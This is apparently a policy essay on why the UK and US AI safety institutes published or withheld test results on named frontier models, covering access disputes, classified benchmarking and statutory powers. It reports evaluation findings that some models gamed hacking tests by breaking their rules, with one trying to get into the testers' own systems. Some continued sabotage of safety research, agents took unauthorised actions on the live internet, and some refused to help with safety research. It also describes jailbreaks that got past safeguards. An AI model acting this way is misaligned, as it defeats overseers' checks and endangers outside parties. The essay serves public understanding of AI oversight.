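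Readers cannot check secret methods, and a published score is less useful if nobody outside government knows what the tasks were or how hard the testers tried. Publishing a few sample tasks and keeping the rest hidden would be a reasonable compromise, since it would let outsiders judge the difficulty without spoiling the whole test.

### Reluctance to certify a model as safe

Both the founding paper and the 2024 policy stated that the UK's AI Safety Institute does not aim to declare any system safe. The institute added that its feedback to developers comes with no warranty of accuracy. The worry is that if the institute reported that a model had failed every biology test, the developer could advertise it as approved by the British government, even though a stronger version of the same test might find a serious danger a month later.

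This explains the institute's careful wording and its refusal to give models a pass or fail, but not why it withheld adverse findings. A report that testers beat a model's safeguards in six hours could hardly be used as a certificate of safety.

If an institute responded by publishing only adverse findings, readers would soon take its silence about a model to mean that the government had found nothing wrong with it. Silence would then serve as the certificate that the institute wanted to avoid issuing. The institute could prevent this by publishing everything that is safe to publish and stating clearly what the tests covered. Publishing nothing would also prevent it, but would be much worse for the public.

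### Immature methods

The UK institute has been frank about the weaknesses of its science. In February 2024 it called its evaluations "preliminary in nature". Later that year it listed unsolved questions in *Early lessons*, including how well a quick test can substitute for a thorough one. A government body with these doubts might reasonably publish less, particularly when its results could affect a company's sales.

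Immature methods are a better reason to withhold reassuring results than alarming ones. Most scores are only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so a failed task is weak evidence that the model is harmless. If the model completes the task, however, the testers have shown that it can do so, at least under the conditions of the test.

The institutes also thought the results were good enough to send to developers and ministers. The UK institute said its evaluations gave governments a basis for deciding whether to intervene. The public could have read the same results with the same warnings, and experts outside government might have found mistakes in the methods sooner.

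The immaturity of its tests is a plausible reason for the UK institute to have withheld results, because a newspaper can drop a caveat that an official briefing would keep. But the institute did not give this as its reason for withholding any particular result, and mentioned it mainly when explaining why its tests could not certify safety. The explanation is weakest for the most recent tests, since the institute had examined more than 30 models by then.

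### Short testing windows and small staffs

The AI Security Institute acknowledged in *Early lessons* that the rush before a launch makes it hard to check results properly. To get around this, it was considering testing earlier "proxy" models similar to the one the developer would release. A rushed test is a good reason not to publish on launch day, but it does not explain why a result stays private for the next six months, when the testers can repeat the work on the released model.

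Writing the report should not take long either, if the UK institute drafts it before the test begins, as it usually does. In April 2026 the institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. But it had more staff by then and the model was particularly newsworthy, so it may not be able to work that fast every time.

The institutes have also had few staff for the amount of work. The UK AI Safety Institute had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and acknowledged that it could not test every released model. It gave this as a reason for choosing which models to test, not for withholding results. Clearing a report for publication takes time from lawyers, security officials and senior researchers, and a small staff may prefer to start on the next model. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

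Comparing the two countries gives little support to the staffing explanation. The American institute was to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times, while the British one receives £66 million a year. Yet the American institute has published at least eight reports on particular models, about as many as the British institute is known to have published. Money may affect how many models an institute can test and how thoroughly, but the public record seems to depend more on what the institute chooses to publish.

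### Fear of losing access

An institute with no legal right of access to a model has a reason not to annoy its developer. If it publishes an embarrassing result, the company can refuse or delay access to its next model, or supply only the version that customers get. The institute might therefore soften a report or decide not to publish it, even if nobody at the company makes a threat.

This would explain why the institutes have published little about closed American models but several reports on open-weight Chinese ones, which anyone can download. But a wish to protect trade secrets or a political preference for criticising foreign products would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone cannot establish the motive. Better evidence would be a draft that an institute weakened after a company complained, or a company that cut off access after an unwelcome report, but no example of either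 has become public.

The institutes can lose access to models. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic had declined to give the UK institute the model. The company's reason was unconfirmed at the time. That same month, the White House asked developers to hold back new models until US agencies had reviewed them, so the refusal is weak evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute for publishing. It does show that the institute could do little when a developer refused access.

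Some evidence weighs against the fear of retaliation. The UK institute published its results on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April 2026, and Anthropic still let the institute test two more models before their launch in June. However, Anthropic had itself drawn attention to those abilities, so the report confirmed the company's own account. A developer might be less willing to keep giving access after a finding that contradicted its safety claims.

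Officials would be least likely to state this reason in public, so their silence is only weak evidence against it. The arrangement creates the incentive whether or not any official consciously acted on it.

### What confidentiality may have bought

The best argument for keeping results private is that developers show more to testers they trust. The AI Security Institute credited Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it in-depth access for work on their safeguards, including non-public tools and details. A tester who knows how a filter works can look for its weak points directly, instead of sending thousands of requests and guessing from the replies. Few companies would share such details with a tester who might publish them.

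The results then have to lead to better protection, and there is evidence that they did. In September 2025 NIST cited security improvements that OpenAI and Anthropic had made after tests by the two institutes. Davies told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". If the concern is a biological attack, it is safer for a developer to fix a weakness privately before launch than for the weakness to be publicized while people can still exploit it.

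Nobody can say how much of this depended on confidentiality, because there is no comparable government tester that published everything and whose access could be compared with the institutes'. Developers also had their own reasons to cooperate, such as learning about weaknesses before criminals did and discouraging stricter laws. The access was also limited. The New York Times reported that the UK institute's researchers do not learn how leading models are trained. The accounts of the fixes come mostly from the companies and the institutes, so the public has to take their word that the private arrangement worked.

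Keeping a fault confidential while a developer repairs it also does not require staying silent afterwards. People who find flaws in ordinary software often report them privately and publish once the maker has issued a fix or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, which looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. AI safeguards are harder to repair completely because rewording an old attack may make it work again, so a testing institute might need to wait longer or leave out more detail.

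Some people with experience of government testing favour more openness. Jake Taylor, whom El-Mallawany described as the founding director of the US institute under its CAISI name, argued in August 2026 that the government should create public, standardised testing tools. By her account, Taylor thinks the benefits of trusted, independent standards outweigh any risk from disclosing them. Neither institute appears to have set a deadline for publishing its findings.

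## Why did the US institute publish tests of Chinese models but few of American ones?

President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directed the US institute to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and NIST has cited no similar order to publish on American ones. That explains the pattern better than the other likely reason, that anyone can download most of the Chinese models and test them without permission. The institute has also revealed more about American models than its report titles suggest, because it compared the Chinese models with American ones and usually named them.

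The institute used similar methods to test American and Chinese models, but had an access agreement only for the American ones. The Chinese models are also open-weight, while most of the American ones are closed. A simple comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of the agreement, the country and the open weights, so the exceptions to the pattern are more useful.

### The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

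The main exceptions are two reports by the US and UK institutes on closed American models, which they tested under voluntary agreements. The report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in November 2024, and the one on OpenAI's o1 came out that December. NIST lists the work as joint pre-deployment testing, but both reports were published shortly after the models launched. Both covered biology, hacking and software development, and the Sonnet report also covered safeguards.

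The US institute tested hacking with 40 capture-the-flag tasks from the public collection Cybench. Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14, a difference too small to rank the two. o1 solved 18, including three cryptography tasks that none of the comparison models had solved. The most awkward result for a developer was that publicly known jailbreaks got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases.

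The institutes called these findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They did not judge whether either model was safe to release. Even so, they published an adverse finding about a named American product while under an agreement with its developer.

### What the Chinese reports measured

Each of the US institute's six reports on Chinese models compares the model with others on standard tasks, or benchmarks. The table gives one hacking result from each of the first five reports. The scores come from the institute's pages, except the American average in the last row, which comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

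| Published | Chinese model | Hacking benchmark | Chinese score | American scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Cybench | 40% | GPT-5 73.5%, gpt-oss 49.5%, Opus 4 46.9% |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | 40% | The same three scores |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated from a sample of tasks) | GPT-5.5 71%, Opus 4.6 46%, GPT-5.4 mini 32% |
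| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 21.4% | Mythos Preview 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | 32.2% | Leading US models, unnamed, 76.2% on average |

CTF-Archive-Diamond is another set of capture-the-flag tasks. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built, is closer to real attacks. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the software to running arbitrary code on the target machine.

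NIST reported that Kimi K3 never reached that last stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20. It did complete a simulated attack on a whole company network in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself if someone first gave it access to the network. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder.

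The sixth report covered GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) dates the report to 17 September and quotes its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, and also ran their own tests. In their simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Other researchers can download GLM-5.3 and check the claim about it without help from Anthropic or Z.ai.

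### How the institute measures a lag in months

The institute often expresses a gap between models in months. To do this, it borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the AI models are the students. If a model's ability is *a* and a task's difficulty is *d*, the chance that the model solves the task is

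*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The institute finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten.

CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so if DeepSeek's model has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The institute found that the American model DeepSeek's most resembled was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, so headlines described DeepSeek as "eight months behind".

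A single ability score can hide large differences between skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96% of the problems in one mathematics contest, the same as GPT-5.5, but less than half as many hacking tasks as GPT-5.5. A Chinese model's lag behind American models in hacking may also differ from its overall lag. The institute found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, which was released six months earlier, and matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, which was released four months earlier. The four-month lag in hacking is within the range of four to seven months that UK AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Kimi K3's overall hacking score is less certain because it is based only on ExploitBench.

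### Checking the Chinese developers' claims

According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results and included private tests. A model that does worse on private tests may have been trained on the public ones.

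Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, placing it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. The assessment also supplied results on hacking and safeguards, for which Z.ai had published none. American developers' claims deserve the same check, but the institute has not published one since 2024.

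The institute's results do not all favour American companies. In 2025 NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but by May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. Hijacking attacks hide instructions in an email or document to trick a model into doing an attacker's work, and no public attack of this kind worked on GLM-5.2.

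The political presentation was less balanced. When the DeepSeek report came out, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The report also measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, a subject with little bearing on weapons or hacking. The scores could still be accurate, and the method is detailed enough for outsiders to repeat many of the tests, but the presentation suggests that the government saw the reports partly as a way to promote American products.

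### What the reports revealed about American models

The institute's reports on Chinese models contain some of the best government evidence about American ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives nine scores each for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute tested these models without "system-level" safeguards, which are filters that developers run around a model. The models still had their training to refuse some requests, so the scores may understate what they could do.

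The institute ran its safeguards tests on the versions of the models that the public gets. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, even though it was building working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. The American models had some adverse results too. In the 2025 report, a common jailbreak got them to answer 8% of overtly malicious requests, which is low only in comparison with the 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model.

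The Kimi K3 report gave less detail about which American models it used. The Decoder gives a single average for the leading American models, 76.2% on ExploitBench. Six days earlier, the institute's highest published score for a named model was 57.2%. The test settings may have changed slightly, since GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two reports. A rise that small probably does not explain the jump, so the average most likely includes newer, stronger models. Readers could learn that some American models had become much better at building attacks, but not which companies had developed them.

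Comparisons are also a poor substitute for a report on an American model. The institute chose the tests to examine the Chinese model, so a weakness found only in an American model could easily go unmentioned. None of the reports on Chinese models measures how much a named American model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Open weights or orders from above?

Open weights made the Chinese tests easier to run and to publish. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and running it on servers the institute controlled. Z.ai could not refuse, watch the tests or supply a special version. The report also contained none of Z.ai's confidential information.

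Permission was probably not the main obstacle, because the institute did not need it to publish reports on American models already on sale. It sent its questions to the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services and published their scores by name. It would need a developer's help to test a version without filters, but not to test the ordinary one.

The institute did not always wait for open weights either. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published a report on the model on 23 July, though NIST said the "hosting setup" limited them to a few tests.

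gpt-oss is a better test of the two explanations because it is an American open-weight model. OpenAI released it in 2025, and the institute could download it just as it downloaded the Chinese models. If open weights decided what the institute published, gpt-oss should have been a natural subject. The institute used it as a comparison in two reports and never devoted one to it. On Cybench it scored 49.5%, higher than any of the Chinese models in NIST's table, although Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on another hacking test. The institute may have ignored gpt-oss simply because OpenAI had stronger models, and one case cannot settle the matter. Still, it fits the view that nationality mattered more than openness.

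The government's instructions also favor publishing tests of Chinese models. The Action Plan directs the institute to "publish evaluations" of frontier models from China, according to NIST. The institute must also assess the abilities of American systems, but NIST's summary includes no requirement to publish those assessments. The first report on a Chinese model came out about two months after the plan.

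The instruction does not explain why the institute stopped publishing reports on American models. The last one came out in December 2024, seven months before the plan existed, and an order to publish on China would not have prevented the institute from publishing on American models as well. The change of administration in January 2025 is a plausible cause, as are developers' objections and the institute's later role as the industry's point of contact in government. No public document settles the question. The instruction probably led the institute to write about Chinese models, and their open weights made it possible to test them thoroughly without negotiating over the results.

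### The halt of June 2026

The institute published few tests of American models, apparently out of habit, until June 2026, when it was reportedly ordered to stop publishing tests of both American and Chinese models.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", directing the treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. The three officials would also decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers,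 so a developer might not learn how its own model did. Under the institute's usual arrangement, the developer gets the results even if the public does not.

A week later, on 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the institute to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The story, which Gizmodo relayed in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. The institute could still test models and share results within government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing.

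Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (text in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement but wanted the institute to work alongside it and to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and give American businesses a reason to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

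If the halt covered all reports, it was brief. CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment 17 days after Budd's letter, and the reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. The institute published these three reports in two months, whereas the previous three had taken seven. It is unclear whether the letter changed anyone's mind or officials had always meant to allow reports on Chinese models. Either way, the outcome suited Budd's argument about Chinese competition better than the argument about open research, because no report devoted to an American model appeared.

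### The case for secrecy and the critics' reply

The administration has barely defended the halt in public. When The Wall Street Journal asked about it, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The security argument comes from the Journal's report that officials were increasingly worried people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

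Some secrecy is defensible. A foreign spy agency could learn from a detailed report which American model is most worth stealing and which kinds of attack it does best. Classified tests can also use unpatched flaws, which would be reckless to describe in public. Such tests may measure the danger better than ExploitBench, which uses only patched flaws.

This argument does not justify withholding every score. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out about five weeks after the reported halt and included Mythos Preview's results with its filters off. If the government had thought such results were dangerous to publish, it would presumably have removed them. Anthropic had also publicized the model's hacking abilities months earlier, so foreign governments already knew it was a good target. The argument is stronger for the contents of classified tests and for unannounced models.

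Critics also complain that the government is hiding the rules. The executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Officials had finished the framework by early August but did not publish it, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not see which models the tests would cover or what would happen after a worrying result.

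In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The Protect Democracy Project was already suing for it. The government's first release of records in that case ran to 132 pages, nearly all blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The opening page revealed little except that Kratsios and another senior technology official had taken part in the discussions. In October the government withheld the framework itself as classified.

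Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that criteria known only to powerful politicians and companies were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and that openness could help avoid mistakes. No evidence of corruption in the framework has become public. The point about mistakes is easier to support, because outsiders can find errors in a published rule without seeing the test questions. For example, they could ask why the framework concentrates on hacking when officials are also worried about biological weapons.

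### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026 the Associated Press raised a further doubt about the institute. Citing unnamed sources, it said the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

The institute was never fully independent of politics. It answers to a commerce secretary whom the president appoints, and Lutnick's remarks about DeepSeek came more than a year before the AP story. But a direct channel to the White House could give the president's staff a say in what the institute tests and publishes before the Commerce Department has reviewed the work. This matters most for American models, because the White House wants American companies to outcompete China's and may not welcome results that embarrass them.

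There is little evidence yet of how the arrangement has affected the institute's work. All six reports on Chinese models came out before the AP story. The newest items on NIST's list are guidance on preparing for incidents and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. Both could improve other people's tests, but neither gives results for a particular model.

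## How did the UK institute come to publish results on named models?

The UK institute published its first model tests in May 2024 without naming the models. It named two models in late 2024 but left names out of its largest report a year later. By spring 2026, it was naming models regularly. The institute has not publicly explained how it decides when to name a model. Its publications show that it worked closely with the developers it named, but no known document records a developer's consent to being named or a new policy on naming.

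The table lists the main publications, apart from those on Chinese models.

| Published | Subject | Models | Had the developer released them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Hacking, science, software tasks, safeguards | Five, under colour names | Yes |
| November and December 2024 | Joint reports with the US institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | Yes, but testing began before release |
| November 2025 | Sabotage of safety research | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | The institute tested Opus 4.5 before release |
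| December 2025 | Trends across the field | More than 30, unnamed | Yes |
| April 2026 | Hacking | Claude Mythos Preview | Announced, but not on general sale |
| July 2026 | Cheating in hacking tests | Three OpenAI and two Anthropic models | Announced, but Mythos Preview had a restricted release |
| August 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour during a test | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Customers cannot get the versions tested |

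### Five models under colour names

In May 2024 the institute, AISI, gave five publicly available models colour names such as Red and Green. Its hacking test had 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 public ones for university students, and 10 private ones that it had commissioned from experts. The private challenges were a check on memorisation, because a model might have read solutions to the public ones during training. The best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges but struggled with the university ones. Models did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, so memorisation probably did not explain their success.

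The institute also asked the models more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology. Most models did about as well as human experts, who had web search and up to an hour per question. The institute reported attacks on the safeguards of four of the five models. It used simple methods to get each of the four to comply with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts. The Green model answered up to 28% of one set of harmful questions without any attack.

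Readers could learn that the chatbots on the market had a lot of biology knowledge, performed poorly at hacking and had weak safeguards, but not which chatbot was labelled Green. Developers knew more because the institute sent each of them detailed findings about its own model. A determined outsider might also have identified some of the models by running the 95 public hacking challenges and matching the scores to the colours, so the colour names hid the most from readers who could not run tests.

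### Names in 2024, then anonymity again

The UK institute named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in joint reports with the US institute in 2024, and it named more American models in 2025. That November, its *Investigating models for misalignment* covered three from Anthropic. The institute gave each model the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and checked whether it would sabotage work meant to make future models safer. It found no sabotage, although two models often refused to help with the research. Much of the post described a new method for making such tests resemble real work, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

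Three weeks later AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pooled its test results without naming the models. The report covered models released between 2022 and October 2025, so AISI was not omitting the names to keep a launch secret. AISI wrote that it wanted to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

For some questions, readers did not need the models' names. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of hacking tasks suited to a person with less than a year's experience. Two years later, the best models completed half of them. In another study, people without scientific training wrote plans for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as those who had only the internet. A government can use these results to judge how quickly a danger is growing without knowing which company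 is ahead.

The missing model names mattered more in the results on safeguards. The institute's expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's protections against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The 40-fold difference that the institute reported compares only these two systems. It does not measure the progress of the whole industry, since the institute found that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems.

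It concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort a company had put into them. It also found that models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Customers therefore cannot assume that a more capable model is better protected. They need to know which company put in the effort, but the institute did not name it.

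### Named results in 2026

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16. The institute plotted nine named models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same chart, so readers could compare the two companies' models.

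Mythos Preview was not on general sale, so most outsiders could not have repeated the test. In May, Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic still considered the model too powerful for general release. By then the institute had tested a newer version, which completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

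Unlike an impressive hacking score, some of the named results were unflattering. Also in April, the AI Security Institute tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way against safety research. Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute urged caution because its methods were still in development and models were getting better at recognising tests.

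AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* followed on 21 July. The institute counted a model as cheating when it broke the rules of a hacking test, or went outside the test's scope, to reach its goal. For example, a model was allowed to attack the target machine but not the software that ran the test. The institute's use of the word does not imply that the model intended to deceive. A separate AI system read the full record of each run and flagged violations. The institute treats the counts as minimums because that system can miss violations.

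All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

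With 475 runs, chance could move each rate by roughly three percentage points in either direction. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, but it could explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. This calculation treats every run as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if the models attempted the same tasks many times.

The published results showed how often each model tried to cheat, and that more capable models did not cheat more. The institute inferred that the way a developer trains a model has a large effect on cheating. It also found that asking the models about their cheating was a poor check, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. Cheating can also inflate scores in the institute's other results. The institute wrote that its staff read the records behind every published ability score, and that to its knowledge no successful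 cheating had affected those scores.

The published results did not show how often the models would cheat in ordinary use. They also showed little about how GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reasoned when they cheated, because the institute did not have full access to those models' written reasoning. The institute had accidentally made one test impossible to solve, and a model responded by running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt failed. The institute described it in detail but did not name the model.

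AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, described a more serious event, in which AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations during a hacking test in late July. The institute found such behaviour in 10 of 122 runs, all with Anthropic's Mythos 5 except one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting real-world harm, and acknowledged that its test design had contributed to the behaviour.

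The report showed that this behaviour was possible, but not how likely it was in the products people use, because the institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The report is also weak evidence that the institute was generally willing to name models. The institute had already contacted outsiders affected by the event, so the event would have been hard to keep private.

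### What made naming possible?

Developers seem to have already announced every model the institute named, so naming them gave away no secret product plans. A model's release does not explain the change, because the institute hid the names of the five models of May 2024 when they were already in public use, but named Mythos Preview before it went on general sale.

Developers' cooperation with the institute is well documented. The institute described its November 2025 tests as part of an "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic". Beaumont wrote a month later that the British government's agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. The July study quoted GPT-5.6 Sol's raw written reasoning, whereas the institute had not been able to see the full raw reasoning of OpenAI's two earlier models.

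Given how much the companies helped, they probably knew that the institute might publish the results. They may not have agreed to be named, however, and none of the institute's main publications on named models mentions such an agreement. All the American models in the first table come from Anthropic or OpenAI, although Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3. This could be because each company decides whether the institute may name its models, or because the institute chose to write about the models whose abilities worried it most.

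The institute's reputation may have helped. Beaumont, its director, wrote that developers kept working with the institute because its tests were "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk", though no developer is the source of that claim. The institute did not need a long track record, since it named Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a year after it was founded. Better methods may have made naming easier to defend, because a company has weaker grounds for disputing a score if the institute has repeated the test many times and had people check the records for cheating.

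A change of policy is the hardest explanation to support. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute promised to publish a selection of its results but did not say whether it would name models, so its policy already allowed both colour names and real ones. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gave transparency and public trust as reasons for publishing the *Trends Report*, but that report did not name the models, so a wish for more openness evidently did not require naming them.

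Whether the institute named models depended mostly on the type of publication. It named them when it reported on one model or one behaviour, and left out names when it surveyed the whole field. The May 2024 results are an exception. They left out names even though they gave separate scores for five models, much as the cheating study did two years later. The institute has not explained what changed between the two.

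The UK institute has not begun naming models on every subject. One of its comparisons found a 40-fold difference between safeguards, and it is not known to have repeated that comparison with the developers named, perhaps to avoid showing attackers which system to try first.

### The September 2026 access dispute

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had reportedly not submitted a model, after Mythos 5.1.

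American officials gave two justifications. One official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The nationality argument would apply to every model these companies make, whereas a delay for security could end as soon as those systems were ready.

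The evidence that a company withheld a model is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had not shared its Mythos model with the institute. Neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation when the article came out. The official's remark implies that the White House had made similar requests about earlier models. If it did, that could also explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but the connection is unproven.

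The dispute did not stop the institute from publishing. On 28 September, when its access to new models was in doubt, AISI posted an adverse finding about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other programs rely on. If AISI had been governed by fear of offending OpenAI, it would probably have waited. However, the threat to its access came from the White House, so holding back the report might not have helped.

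The White House soon backed down. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cited an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give the institute early access without defying the administration. The next day Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, said testing before release would continue. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal.

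Access had therefore resumed by December 2026, but on the same voluntary terms as before, since the reversal allowed companies to share their models without requiring them to. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Should the institute have legal powers?

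The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, objected to voluntary access before the dispute began. In May 2024 it pointed out that the government's testers could see a model only if its developer agreed, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported. The government planned in 2024 to put its own institute on a statutory footing but had still not done so in mid-November 2026, when Cavanaugh and Camilleri described that institute as relying on developers' goodwill.

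Parliament could write the institute into law without giving it any right to see a model. That would make it harder for a minister to close the institute or change its purpose. But only a power of access, with a penalty for refusal, would have given the institute leverage over a company that declined to submit a model.

Some support for compulsory testing comes from inside the industry. The Next Web noted that figures such as Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed independent referees to examine models before release. At present, a company that submits its models risks an unwelcome report, while a rival that refuses does not. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage.

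The British government has preferred flexible regulation. Its factsheet on the *Trends Report* describes an approach where existing regulators respond to how people use AI, and rejects "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". On the day of Narayan's announcement, the institute published its view of good technical practice for developers and said it would work with industry to develop it.

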